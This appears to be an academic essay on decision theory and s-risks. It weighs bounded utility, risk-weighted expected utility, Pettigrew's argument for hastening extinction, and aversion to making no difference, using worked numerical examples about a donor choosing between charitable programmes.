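The donor gave up her veto because her rule left out a small probability. Suppose she now includes every probability but limits how much any outcome can count. More suffering always makes an outcome worse, but never worse than a fixed limit. If she chooses by expected value on that scale, she satisfies Independence, and the company's money pump no longer works on her.

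### A scale with a limit

If *S* is the number of years of severe suffering in an outcome and *L* is the limit, a simple formula with this property is

badness = *L* × *S*/(*S* + *L*).

The curve starts out almost straight, with each year of suffering adding about one unit of badness. It bends as *S* approaches *L*, where the badness is half of *L*, and then flattens out just below *L*. If *L* is 10¹³ units, 10¹⁵ years of suffering have a badness of 9.9 × 10¹², and ten billion times as much suffering, 10²⁵ years, has a badness of almost exactly 10¹³, which is only about 1% worse.

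A disaster with probability *p* can then add at most *p* × *L* to the expected badness. A sure loss with badness *x* is therefore worse than any chance of disaster smaller than *x*/*L*, however large the disaster, so negative fanaticism is false. Without a limit, for any probability above zero, some disaster would be bad enough to outweigh the loss. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, someone who goes by expected value can therefore avoid negative fanaticism only by accepting a lower bound on value, which is an upper limit on badness. Counting each further year for less than the one before isn't enough, because badness can still grow without limit, as it does on the square-root scale mentioned earlier.

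Even with a limit, very unlikely outcomes can still affect decisions. Kosonen points out that a person with a bounded scale will still give Pascal's mugger something, because even a tiny chance of avoiding the worst is worth a little. If the donor gives his threat a probability of one in 10 quadrillion and *L* is 10¹³, she should accept up to a thousandth of a year of severe suffering, or about nine hours, to stop him. He can't increase that amount much by threatening more people, but he could make the same threat again the next day.

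### How low does the limit have to be?

The donor's programme lowers the probability of a catastrophe with 10¹⁵ years of suffering by 10⁻⁸, and the alternative prevents 10⁵ years of suffering for certain. The alternative's benefit is so small that none of these limits noticeably affects it, but a low limit makes the catastrophe count for much less.

| Limit *L* | Badness of the catastrophe | Expected value of the programme | Better option |
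|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 100 | Rival, 1,000 to 1 |
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 10,000 | Rival, 10 to 1 |
| 10¹³ | 9.9 × 10¹² | 99,000 | About equal |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 million | Programme, 50 to 1 |
| None | 10¹⁵ | 10 million | Programme, 100 to 1 |

The programme beats the rival only if *L* is above about 10¹³ units. In the lopsided version of the case, where most of the expected suffering comes from a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe of 10²¹ years, *L* must be above about 9 × 10¹⁸.

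So a critic of the s-risk programme needs the limit to be low, and it is hard to find a reason for any particular number. A finite universe would set a limit, because it can hold only so much suffering, but Kosonen notes that this limit is so high that tiny chances of enormous outcomes still dominate the calculation. A limit low enough to defeat the programme has strange consequences. If *L* is 10¹², then 11 billion people suffering without a break for 90,000 years counts as only about 10% worse than the same people suffering for 900 years.

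The critic could instead choose *L* by working backwards from the gambles she wants to refuse. If she would never give up 10⁵ units for odds worse than one in 10 billion, she can set *L* at 10¹⁵. But then she can't cite the limit as a reason to refuse those gambles, because she chose it to fit them.

### Limiting badness or limiting utility

A limit can mean two things. It may be a claim about how bad outcomes are, so that a catastrophe with 10²⁵ years of suffering is hardly worse than one with 10¹⁵. Or the donor may agree that the larger catastrophe is 10 billion times as bad, but base her decisions on separate numbers, called utilities, and limit only those. Beckstead and Thomas regard the second kind of limit as an extreme attitude to risk.

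Suppose the donor's utilities follow the formula above with *L* at 10¹², and she faces 10¹⁵ years of suffering for certain. She can exchange this for a 0.2% chance of no suffering and a 99.8% chance of 10²⁵ years. The exchange lowers the expected disutility from 0.999 × 10¹² to 0.998 × 10¹², so she should accept. Accepting will almost certainly multiply the suffering by 10 billion, which she agrees would be 10 billion times worse.

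The best argument for limiting utilities comes from decision theory. A standard axiom, Continuity, implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble with a small enough chance of C, and A otherwise, is better than getting B for certain. Let A be no suffering, B a mild loss, and C the St. Petersburg game with units of disutility in place of dollars. C has infinite expected disutility, and so does any gamble with a chance of C, however small. No such gamble is better than B, which violates Continuity. Kosonen shows that the axiom therefore requires utilities to have both an upper and a lower limit, and calls bounded utility the orthodox view in decision theory.

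This shows at most that a limit exists, and that limit may be far above 10¹³. A fanatic can also reject Continuity for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, having already given up other principles for such gambles.

Kosonen adds that limited utilities can conflict with the principle, which utilitarians often rely on, that a prospect is better overall if it is better for everyone. Imagine that *L* is a trillion units and that a trillion people face one of two prospects. In the first, everyone suffers severely for a year. In the second, a coin toss decides whether everyone suffers for 2.2 years or nobody suffers. If we judge each person's prospects by their expected suffering, the second is worse for everyone, at 1.1 years each instead of one. But the first has a disutility of 500 billion and the second an expected disutility of only about 344 billion, so limiting disutility makes the second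 prospect rank as better. According to Kosonen, a similar conflict arises if people are averse to risk in their own lives. Ignoring small probabilities can also violate the principle, so this conflict is no reason to prefer discounting them.

### More victims of the same torment

If badness itself is capped, each additional victim must eventually matter less than the one before. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) discusses views on which further happy people add less and less value. He finds these views less implausible than some, but says we can't defensibly make the same claim about people whose lives are full of suffering. He writes that the badness of more such suffering "would never decline".

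One reason to think that numbers matter less for happiness is that variety matters. MacAskill's *The Saturation View* suggests that the value of a life or experience depends partly on how many similar ones already exist, so near-duplicates add less and less. In Forethought's draft of *The Saturation View*, which first set out the idea, this limits how much value anyone can achieve, so no tiny chance can have arbitrarily high expected value. Applied to suffering, the same reasoning implies that a trillion identical minds in identical pain are much less bad than a trillion minds in different kinds of pain. This is hard to accept, because even if an exact repeat of a happy experience may add little to the richness of the world, one prisoner's pain is no easier to bear because another prisoner feels the same.

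A limit on badness also makes trivial benefits too important. Kosonen imagines a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads gives many people unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. In the second, heads gives vastly more people unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If the first group is large enough to bring badness close to its limit, the extra victims hardly count, so the rule can rank the second gamble higher. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to achieve a near-best future, makes a similar objection that doesn't involve risk. If a world is already close to the limit, it could be right to add any amount of suffering for a small amount of happiness. Forethought concludes that any limit on badness low enough to matter in practice seems implausible.

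These are strong objections to saying that later victims matter less. Someone who limits only her utilities can avoid saying that, but she still has to choose the second option in the lollipop case.

### Limits on one side or both

The donor might have to choose between preventing suffering and creating happiness. Suppose another programme has a 10⁻⁸ chance of creating 10²⁰ years of happy life, and a happy year counts as much as a year of severe suffering until a cap applies. We can cap suffering, happiness, or both at 10¹³ units each.

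| What has a limit | Utopia programme | S-risk programme | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10¹² | 10⁷ | Utopia, 100,000 to 1 |
| Both | 10⁵ | 10⁵ | About equal |
| Happiness only | 10⁵ | 10⁷ | S-risk, 100 to 1 |
| Suffering only | 10¹² | 10⁵ | Utopia, 10 million to 1 |

If good and bad outcomes have equal limits, neither programme is worth more than 10⁵ units, so bets on utopia and bets against astronomical suffering both become much less important. This rule appeals to anyone who thinks long-odds bets are equally suspect whether they aim to create good or prevent harm. But the rule faces all the objections to limiting the badness of suffering.

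A limit on happiness alone fits Parfit's view that the badness of suffering never declines. It also helps the s-risk programme far more than any modest intensity weight could. The donor would refuse Satan's offer of a tiny chance of countless happy planets, but she would still be a negative fanatic, willing to sacrifice almost anything to prevent a large enough hell.

She might also have to prefer extinction. In an illustration from Forethought, if goodness has a limit but badness does not, the worst future we could bring about is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If those two futures were the only alternatives to extinction, extinction would be preferable whenever the chance of the worst was above about one in 10,000.

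A limit on suffering alone has the opposite effects. It would protect the donor from muggers who threaten suffering, but not from those who promise happiness. She would accept Satan's offer even more readily than Pascal did, because a billion years of agony for everyone on Earth could count for no more than *L*, while the happy planets would count in full. It is hard to see why more happy people should matter in full when more tortured people hardly matter.

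Two-sided limits can apply to happiness and suffering separately or to the balance between them. In the earlier example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, suppose each being contributes one year and both limits are 10¹³. If we limit the two totals separately, each is almost at its limit, and the future is worth practically nothing. If we subtract the suffering from the happiness first, the balance is still about 10³⁵ happy years, and the future is almost as good as possible. So an s-risk that affects one being in 10 billion can either cancel the value of a utopia or make no noticeable difference to it, depending on where we apply the limits.

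Forethought finds separate limits more natural, but points out that they make even a tiny proportion of suffering disastrous. Limiting the balance has a different drawback. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled a million galaxies of misery, one more flourishing planetary system could make the whole future count as mostly great, and one more miserable system could make it count as terrible.

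Someone who can't decide among these views might average them, but the result depends on how she puts them on a common scale. Suppose she gives equal credence to the view behind the one-in-10,000 figure and to two others on which the worst future is exactly as bad as the best is good. If she assumes that all three agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, extinction is preferable when the chance of the worst future is above about one in 3,300. If she assumes instead that they agree on how much worse the worst future is than extinction, the chance must be above 40%. Forethought thinks neither method is plausible, because both make the weight of each view depend on how much of the universe we happen to be able to reach.

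### Suffering elsewhere

If the limit applies to the total suffering in the world, what the donor can achieve depends on how much suffering there is elsewhere. Suppose *L* is 10¹² and *U* years of severe suffering have happened or will happen elsewhere whatever she does. Under the formula, preventing one year then counts for only (*L*/(*L* + *U*))² of what it would count for if *U* were zero. The catastrophe here and the rival's benefit both count for less, but by different proportions.

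| Suffering elsewhere, in years | Value of the rival | Value of the programme | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 | Rival, 10 to 1 |
| 10¹² | 25,000 | 5,000 | Rival, 5 to 1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.1 | 5 | Programme, 50 to 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | Programme, 100 to 1 |

If there is no suffering elsewhere, the first trillion years of the catastrophe use up half of the scale, so the rest hardly count. If there are 10¹⁸ years of suffering elsewhere, they have already used up almost all of the scale. Each year of the catastrophe then counts for very little, but the last counts for nearly as much as the first, so the programme regains its original lead of 100 to 1.

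Forethought concludes from this effect that, in practice, people who accept a limit on the value of the whole universe should choose as if there were no limit. The universe may be far larger than the part we can observe and contain vast numbers of other civilisations. If so, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a curve is almost straight over a small enough stretch. But if the universe contained infinite suffering, its badness would already be at the limit and neither of the donor's options would be worth anything.

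The conclusion also depends on the shape of the curve. Another formula with a limit is

badness = *L* × (1 − e^(−*S*/*L*)).

Here, a known amount of suffering elsewhere, *U*, multiplies the value of both options by the same factor, e^(−*U*/*L*). If *L* is 10¹², the rival stays ahead by 10 to 1 however much suffering distant galaxies contain. A catastrophe of 10¹⁵ years is never a small change, because its size matters relative to *L*, not to the total.

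This stops distant events from affecting the donor's choice only if she leaves happiness out of the total. If she subtracts happy years from *S* and uses the same formula when the result is negative, happiness becomes more valuable the more of it there is, and she becomes a positive fanatic. The reverse happened in Russell's case, where limiting the value of happy lives made each miserable life twice as bad as the one before.

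Russell also describes a model that applies one limit to what happens nearby and another to what happens far away, then adds the results. Suffering elsewhere can't change the value of preventing suffering here, but the location of the victims matters. If 10¹⁵ people suffer for a year in one galaxy and *L* is 10¹², the badness is about 10¹². If half of them suffer in another galaxy instead, the badness almost doubles, though nobody is worse off.

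A limit on the total can favor the kind of long shot it was meant to rule out. In an example about happiness from Beckstead and Thomas, people should bet on an unlikely conspiracy theory about history. A similar example applies to suffering. Suppose historians are 99.9% sure that the past contained 10¹⁵ years of severe suffering, but there is a 0.1% chance that the records are forged and it contained almost none. If *L* is 10¹², then under either formula, an act that spares 10,000 people a year of suffering only if the records are forged is better than one that spares a million people a year of suffering only if the records are genuine.

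The catastrophe itself can have the same effect. In the donor's case, there is a 1% chance that it happens anyway, and the rival's benefit would then count for almost nothing, so the rival loses about 1% of its value. If the baseline risk were 99%, the rival would be worth only about 1,000 units, while the programme would still be worth about 10,000 at an *L* of 10¹², so she should fund the programme. The baseline risk did not affect the comparison on an unlimited scale, but with a cap, a high baseline risk favours the programme, even though the programme achieves no more than before.

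## Risk aversion about outcomes and risk aversion about making a difference

A person who dislikes gambles could give more weight to the ways things might go badly while keeping every value and probability as it is, rather than capping values or ignoring small probabilities. The effect on the case for preventing s-risks depends on whether she fears that the world will turn out terribly or that her own effort will be wasted.

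### Weighting outcomes by rank

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility, the best-known rule for risk aversion about outcomes. Pettigrew's *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) introduces it with a birdwatcher called Sheila. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. She enjoys every new species equally, so the second trip has the higher expected value, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. We can't explain that choice by saying that extra species matter less to her.

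To apply Buchak's rule, we rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, since Sheila will get at least that. For each step up the ranking, we add the improvement multiplied by a weight, which depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the outcomes have utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, in rising order, and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the option is worth

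*u*₁ + *R*(*p*₂ + *p*₃) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *R*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂).

The risk function *R* turns probabilities into weights and rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If *R*(*x*) = *x*, we get ordinary expected utility. Pettigrew uses *R*(*x*) = *x*ⁿ, which makes a person risk-averse when *n* is above 1. At *n* = 2, the gamble is worth (1/2)² × 100 = 25 species to Sheila. She prefers the safe trip at any *n* above about 1.03.

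According to Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak suggests that a risk-averse person can reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. Caring five times as much means that *R*(1/2) is 1/6, so *n* is about 2.6.

The rule treats tiny probabilities of good and bad outcomes very differently. If an outcome has probability *p* and is better than all the other possible outcomes, its weight is *p*ⁿ. If it is worse than all the others, its weight is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about *np* when *p* is small.

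| Probability | Weight as the best outcome (*n* = 2) | Weight as the worst outcome (*n* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | about 1 in 50 million |

Risk aversion makes long shots at great goods almost worthless but makes remote disasters count for more. If value has no limit, it doesn't eliminate fanaticism in either direction. At *n* = 2 and odds of one in a million, a good has to be more than a trillion times as large as the sure good Sheila would give up for it, while a disaster has to be only about 500,000 times as large as the sure loss she would accept to avoid it. Under expected value, the threshold is a million times in both cases.

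On this family of risk functions, a remote disaster counts for at most *n* times its probability, which is only about 2.6 times even at Buchak's limit. Other functions can give it far more weight. With *R*(*x*) = 1 − √(1 − *x*), Sheila values an even chance of 100 birds at 29 birds, as she would at *n* = 1.77. But a worst outcome with probability *p* has a weight of √*p*, so a one-in-100-million disaster counts for 10,000 times its probability. Two people who make the same choices about coin tosses can therefore disagree enormously about remote catastrophes, so knowing how someone feels about ordinary gambles won't tell us which function to use.

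### The donor's programme

In the donor's case, the programme lowers a 1-in-100 risk of a catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, and the catastrophe involves 10¹⁵ years of severe suffering. If she is averse to bad outcomes and *n* = 2, the catastrophe's weight falls by

(0.99 + 10⁻⁸)² − 0.99² ≈ 1.98 × 10⁻⁸,

so the programme is worth about 2 × 10⁷ units, twice its expected value. The rival prevents 10⁵ units whatever else happens and is still worth exactly 10⁵. The programme's lead grows from 100 to 1 to about 200 to 1.

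The extra weight shrinks as the catastrophe becomes more likely. At a baseline risk of one half, the programme would be worth its expected value of 10⁷. At 99%, it would be worth only 2 × 10⁵, twice as much as the rival, because escaping the catastrophe would then be unlikely. By contrast, a cap on badness favours the programme when the baseline risk is high.

The doubling also assumes that the catastrophe determines how the world as a whole turns out. If the total amount of suffering in the universe is uncertain by far more than 10¹⁵ years, for reasons unrelated to the catastrophe, then the catastrophe could strike in a world that is otherwise among the best possible or among the worst. The extra weight on the bad cases then cancels the reduced weight on the good ones, and the programme is again worth about 10⁷.

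Risk aversion matters more to the comparison between the s-risk programme and attempts to create a utopia. The utopia programme from the previous section, with its 10⁻⁸ chance of 10²⁰ happy years, has by far the higher expected value. At *n* = 2, if there is no other chance of such a utopia, the utopia programme is worth (10⁻⁸)² × 10²⁰ = 10⁴ units, and the s-risk programme is about 2,000 times better. But if a utopia already has a probability of 1 in 1,000, raising that probability by 10⁻⁸ is worth about 2 × 10⁹ units, and the utopia programme is about 100 times better. So someone who rejects utopian long shots because she is risk-averse needs to believe that a utopia is very unlikely to come about otherwise.

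### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew applies Buchak's rule to the survival of humanity. He compares three options: doing nothing, giving to a Happy Future Fund that tries to secure a long and happy future, and giving to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful and painless human extinction. He supposes that there are four possible futures and measures utility in years of extraordinarily happy life. The long futures have a population of 10 billion for a billion years.

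| Future | Utility | Probability if you do nothing | Change from Happy Future Fund | Change from Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | The rest | +2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | +6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +10⁻¹⁰ | −2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

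The long miserable future is an s-risk. Pettigrew imagines that a small oligarchy might enslave almost everyone. He assumes that the Happy Future Fund makes this future slightly more likely, because an effort to make the future both long and happy might make it long but not happy. Safety research can also give ideas to people who want to do harm, as when virologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

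Someone who maximizes expected utility should give to the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew writes that if your risk function is *x*ⁿ with *n* above 1.5, you should instead prefer the Quiet End Foundation to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the Happy Future Fund. His appendix works out only the case of *n* = 1.5. The printed total for the Quiet End Foundation seems to have misplaced digits, since his inputs give about 9,983,000,700,000 rather than 9,983,007,000,000, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

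His numbers in fact lead to this ranking at much lower levels of risk aversion. The gains and losses that matter come almost entirely from the best and worst futures. If we change their probabilities slightly, the weight of the worst future changes by about *n* times the change in its probability. The weight of the best future changes by *n* × (10⁻⁶)ⁿ⁻¹ times the change in its probability. The Happy Future Fund adds three times as much probability to the best future as to the worst, so it is worse than doing nothing when

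3 × (10⁻⁶)ⁿ⁻¹ < 1,

which is true for any *n* above about 1.08. Someone who would take 47 new species for certain over an even chance of 100 is already averse enough. The next table shows how much each donation adds compared with doing nothing.

| *n* | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | +2 billion | −2,000 |
| 1.05 | +0.5 billion | +1 billion |
| 1.1 | −0.3 billion | +1.6 billion |
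| 1.5 | −1.5 billion | +3 billion |

The first row shows why so little risk aversion is enough. The Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the best and worst futures by exactly the same amount, although the best is 1,000 times as likely. These effects cancel in expected utility, so the donation is nearly neutral before risk aversion is considered, and almost any *n* above 1 makes it better than doing nothing. Pettigrew admits that the shifts are speculative, but the result depends heavily on the one in this row.

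*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) uses different numbers, which he kept when the journal *The Monist* published the paper in 2024. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1 in 100, the long happy future 1 in 100,000 and the long miserable future 1 in 10 million. Each donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion to their original size, which removes the earlier coincidence. The mediocre future now has a utility of 10¹¹, and extinction has a utility of 10⁴.

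With proportional shifts, the ranking depends roughly on whether the best future's weight, 10⁻⁵ⁿ, exceeds the worst future's probability, 10⁻⁷. They are equal at *n* = 1.4, and including the mediocre future raises the point where the ranking changes to about 1.41. Pettigrew again gives the result for *n* above 1.5, which is now close to that point. The ranking at *n* = 1.5 would reverse if art and science made the happy future somewhere between two and three times as good.

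The revised model's result depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future. If that probability is one in a billion, as in the first version, and the other numbers stay the same, a risk-averse person should prefer extinction only if *n* is above about 230. At lower values of *n*, the loss of the mediocre future, which is by far the most likely, outweighs the reduced risk of misery. At *n* = 2, the argument works only if the miserable future has a probability of at least about one in 100 million, and nobody can say whether it does. In both versions, someone who ignores the worst one-in-a-million tail of outcomes should prefer the Happy Future Fund, so Pettigrew's conclusion depends on a tiny probability in the way that critics of s-risk work object to.

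Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to the standard case for improving the long-term future, not as advice to hasten extinction, and he hopes that it goes wrong somewhere. Buchak's rule doesn't by itself favour extinction. According to Pettigrew, she used the same rule in a 2019 lecture to argue that preventing extinction is better than improving the health of people alive now, which in turn is better than raising the chance of a wonderful future.

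### Preventing misery without extinction

Pettigrew's donor cannot choose to work on s-risks. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that we could try to prevent the miserable future directly, for example by opposing permanent totalitarianism, factory farming or war. Whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to turn a given chance of the miserable future into a chance of a mediocre or happy one than into a chance of extinction.

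We can check this with the numbers in Pettigrew's first model. At *n* = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation adds about 2,997 million units by taking 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the probability of misery and making its other changes. A fund that moved the same probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one would add about 3,000 million, and one that moved it to the happy future would add about 3,003 million. Nearly all of the benefit comes from making misery less likely, and almost none from extinction. The choice between these kinds of work therefore depends mostly on how much of the risk each can remove for the same money.

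Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone could end humanity quietly. A voluntary movement would need everyone to stop having children, and the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail. The methods more likely to work, such as a great war, extreme climate change or reckless development of AI, could easily leave survivors in a worse world. If so, working for extinction would also raise the probability of a miserable future. This is a strong practical objection to the argument that extinction is more reliable than defeating a threat such as totalitarianism, which can return. The s-risk programme therefore still looks like the best choice for someone who fears bad outcomes.

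However, fearing bad outcomes differs from caring most about suffering. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that our planet and another have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. We can end life here now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting us prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. Waiting cuts the chance of a dystopia there from 30% to 15%. Yet at *n* = 2, waiting ranks lower, with a value of −15.5 compared with −2 for going extinct now.

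This is because waiting makes the middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, much more likely, and so reduces the weight of the best outcome faster than that of the worst. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering would wait, but a risk-averse person who also values happiness might not, even though she considers the gamble on each planet unacceptable.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Pettigrew also argues for a stronger conclusion, that even people who don't mind risk should support extinction. His example is a hiker leading a group of eight, all tied to the same rope. She can climb on through a dangerous section or take everyone down. They all value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three of them are risk-averse enough to want to descend, and she can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should descend. He infers that when our choices could harm other people, we should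 combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, we should be cautious on their behalf.

If he is right, the donor should use a risk-averse rule for s-risks whatever her own attitude to risk. Buchak's version of the principle is stricter. She says that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose as if they had the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew finds this too strong, because it would apply even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person was that cautious.

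Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer a different explanation, that perhaps the hiker should descend because she shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know how the patient feels about risk in general. On this explanation, the hiker has no reason to adopt anyone else's risk function.

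They add that deferring to other people's attitudes can make us favour one policy over another that seems equally good. Suppose Ann prefers a small benefit for certain to a gamble that would almost certainly give her the same benefit, with a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. Bob prefers a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. Buchak's rule allows both preferences. One policy gives each of them the option they prefer, and another gives each the option they like less:

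| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, preferred policy | Small | Small | Small |
| Bob, preferred policy | Large | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ann, other policy | Large | Nothing | Small |
| Bob, other policy | Small | Small | Nothing |

Under either policy, there is a 1% chance that one person gets the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. An impartial person doesn't care which of them is Ann, so they should be indifferent between the policies. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that we probably can't infer what is good for people from their attitudes to risk, so we have less reason to defer to those attitudes when we act for them.

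Future people raise a further difficulty because our choices affect who will exist. Suppose that if you have a child in your twenties, she will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. If you wait until your thirties, you will have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life but will grow up to love risk. Either choice will be wrong by the attitude of the child you have, since the cautious child would favor waiting and the risk-loving child would favor the gamble. We could judge each choice by the attitude of the child it would produce, but then it could be right to raise a child in a slightly worse place just because people who grow up there mind risk less.

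Mogensen has a more basic objection to using this principle in a utilitarian argument. Suppose two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a welfare level of 5. We could toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have *n* = 2, so the toss is worth only 11/4 = 2.75 to each, and both would refuse it. But the toss is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11. Respecting their attitudes means leaving them as they are, but if we combine their risk functions into one and apply it to the total, as Pettigrew proposes, we toss the coin against the wishes of both.

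So respecting each person's attitude to risk sometimes requires choosing an option that is certain to produce a lower total of wellbeing, which no total utilitarian can accept. Pettigrew's method avoids this requirement, but Mogensen says we can then no longer justify the method as a form of respect. He thinks the ideal of respecting these attitudes belongs in a moral theory on which we must be able to justify our actions to each person.

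Even there, he doubts that it can guide choices about the long-term future. To work out what a gamble is worth to someone, we need to know her welfare in every possible outcome, and she has no welfare in outcomes where she doesn't exist. We could consider only people who are certain to exist, but this leaves out most of the people an s-risk would affect. We could instead work out what each person can expect if a given population exists, and then apply Buchak's rule again to the possible populations. In an example that Mogensen credits to Timothy Williamson, this lowers a gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.55 merely because one possible outcome contains an extra person with a good life.

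These objections seem to defeat the claim that everyone must be cautious for the sake of future people, but they don't show that the donor is wrong to be cautious about outcomes herself.

### Aversion to making no difference

When people call a donation risky, they often mean that it will probably achieve nothing. The donor might dislike that thought without fearing for the world at all. To apply Buchak's rule to this worry, we rank the possible differences she could make, compared with what would happen if she did nothing. The s-risk programme will almost certainly change nothing, and success is the best outcome on this ranking, so at *n* = 2 the programme is worth

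(10⁻⁸)² × 10¹⁵ = 0.1 units.

The rival makes the same difference every time, so it is worth 10⁵, and the donor should prefer it by a million to one. Aversion to bad outcomes doubled the programme's value, but aversion to making no difference divides it by 100 million. The rival is better at any *n* above 1.25. At 1.25, an even chance of sparing 100 people is worth as much as sparing 42 for certain, and many people are at least that cautious.

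This kind of aversion also makes the donor extremely afraid of doing harm. Here are three programmes that all reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸ overall:

| Programme | Expected value | Averse to bad outcomes, *n* = 2 | Averse about own difference, *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only help | 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ | 0.1 |
| Has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the catastrophe | 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ | −2 × 10⁶ |
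| Has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing it | 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ | −2 × 10¹² |
| Rival | 10⁵ | 10⁵ | 10⁵ |

Someone who cares about outcomes is indifferent between the first three programmes, since each leaves the world with the same chance of catastrophe. The donor who cares about the difference she makes would consider the second one seriously harmful, although it is eleven times as likely to prevent the catastrophe as to cause it. This at least avoids the dangerous choices that could result from ignoring improbable differences.

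But she is still fanatical, only at much higher stakes. If the catastrophe involved more than 10²¹ years of suffering, then even at *n* = 2 she would prefer the programme that can only help.

The size of the group also matters. If 100,000 donors together cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 and judge their combined effort as a single action, their programmes are worth 10⁹ units at *n* = 2, against 10¹⁰ for the rivals. They should still choose the rivals at that value, but the switch to them now happens at an *n* of about 1.67 instead of 1.25. At *n* = 1.5, then, each donor would choose the rival if deciding alone but the s-risk programme if deciding as part of the group.

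### Is this benevolence?

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that wanting to make a difference can conflict with wanting the world to be better. They describe Jon, who hears about a landslide in a nearby town. If it is severe, he can save six people and 14 others will die, and if it is mild, he can save two and one other will die. Jon hopes that it is severe, because he would then save more lives. A benevolent person wouldn't share this hope, even though it does no harm, since Jon can't affect the landslide and will help either way. Similarly, a patient wouldn't hope for a deadlier illness so that his treatment could add more years to his life.

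Risk aversion turns this odd preference into bad choices. Greaves and colleagues have met many people who would rather fund poverty relief than work on existential risks, or who split their donations among several charities, even when they think another choice would do more good in expectation. These people often say they are averse to risk, but Greaves and colleagues reply that this makes sense only as an aversion to risk in the difference they make themselves. One person's donation barely affects how uncertain the total amount of good in the world is. To see how aversion to risk in one's own difference can favor splitting, suppose two charities each have an independent, even chance of success, and a successful charity saves 100 lives with the full donation or 50 with half. At *n* = 2, giving everything to one charity is worth 25 lives and splitting the money is worth 31.25.

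They show that such a person will violate stochastic dominance. For example, a coin toss will decide whether 20 people suffer (heads) or ten (tails), and you can press a button that changes these numbers to nine for heads and 19 for tails. Pressing it replaces an even chance of 20 or ten victims with an even chance of 19 or nine, which is better. But compared with doing nothing, pressing it spares 11 people if the coin lands heads and harms nine more if it lands tails. At *n* = 2, this difference is worth −9 + (1/4) × 20 = −4, so someone averse to risk in the difference she makes will not press the button.

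Greaves and colleagues also argue that groups of such people can defeat their own shared aims. We can adapt the example of Sheila's birds to two donors who could spare people from suffering. One can spare 49 people for certain, or 100 if a coin toss lands heads. The other can spare 49 different people for certain, or 100 if the same toss lands tails. If both choose the certain option, they spare 98 people. If both gamble, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to spare 100.

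Pettigrew considers a version in which Sheila faces both choices herself. He argues that if she knows this in advance, she can plan to take both gambles, which together carry no risk. Two donors who care about the total can do the same by agreeing to gamble. But a donor who cares only about the difference she herself makes will refuse, even if she knows the other has already gambled, because she still has a one-half chance of achieving nothing. The s-risk case is similar if many research teams each try a different safeguard and only one of the safeguards will work.

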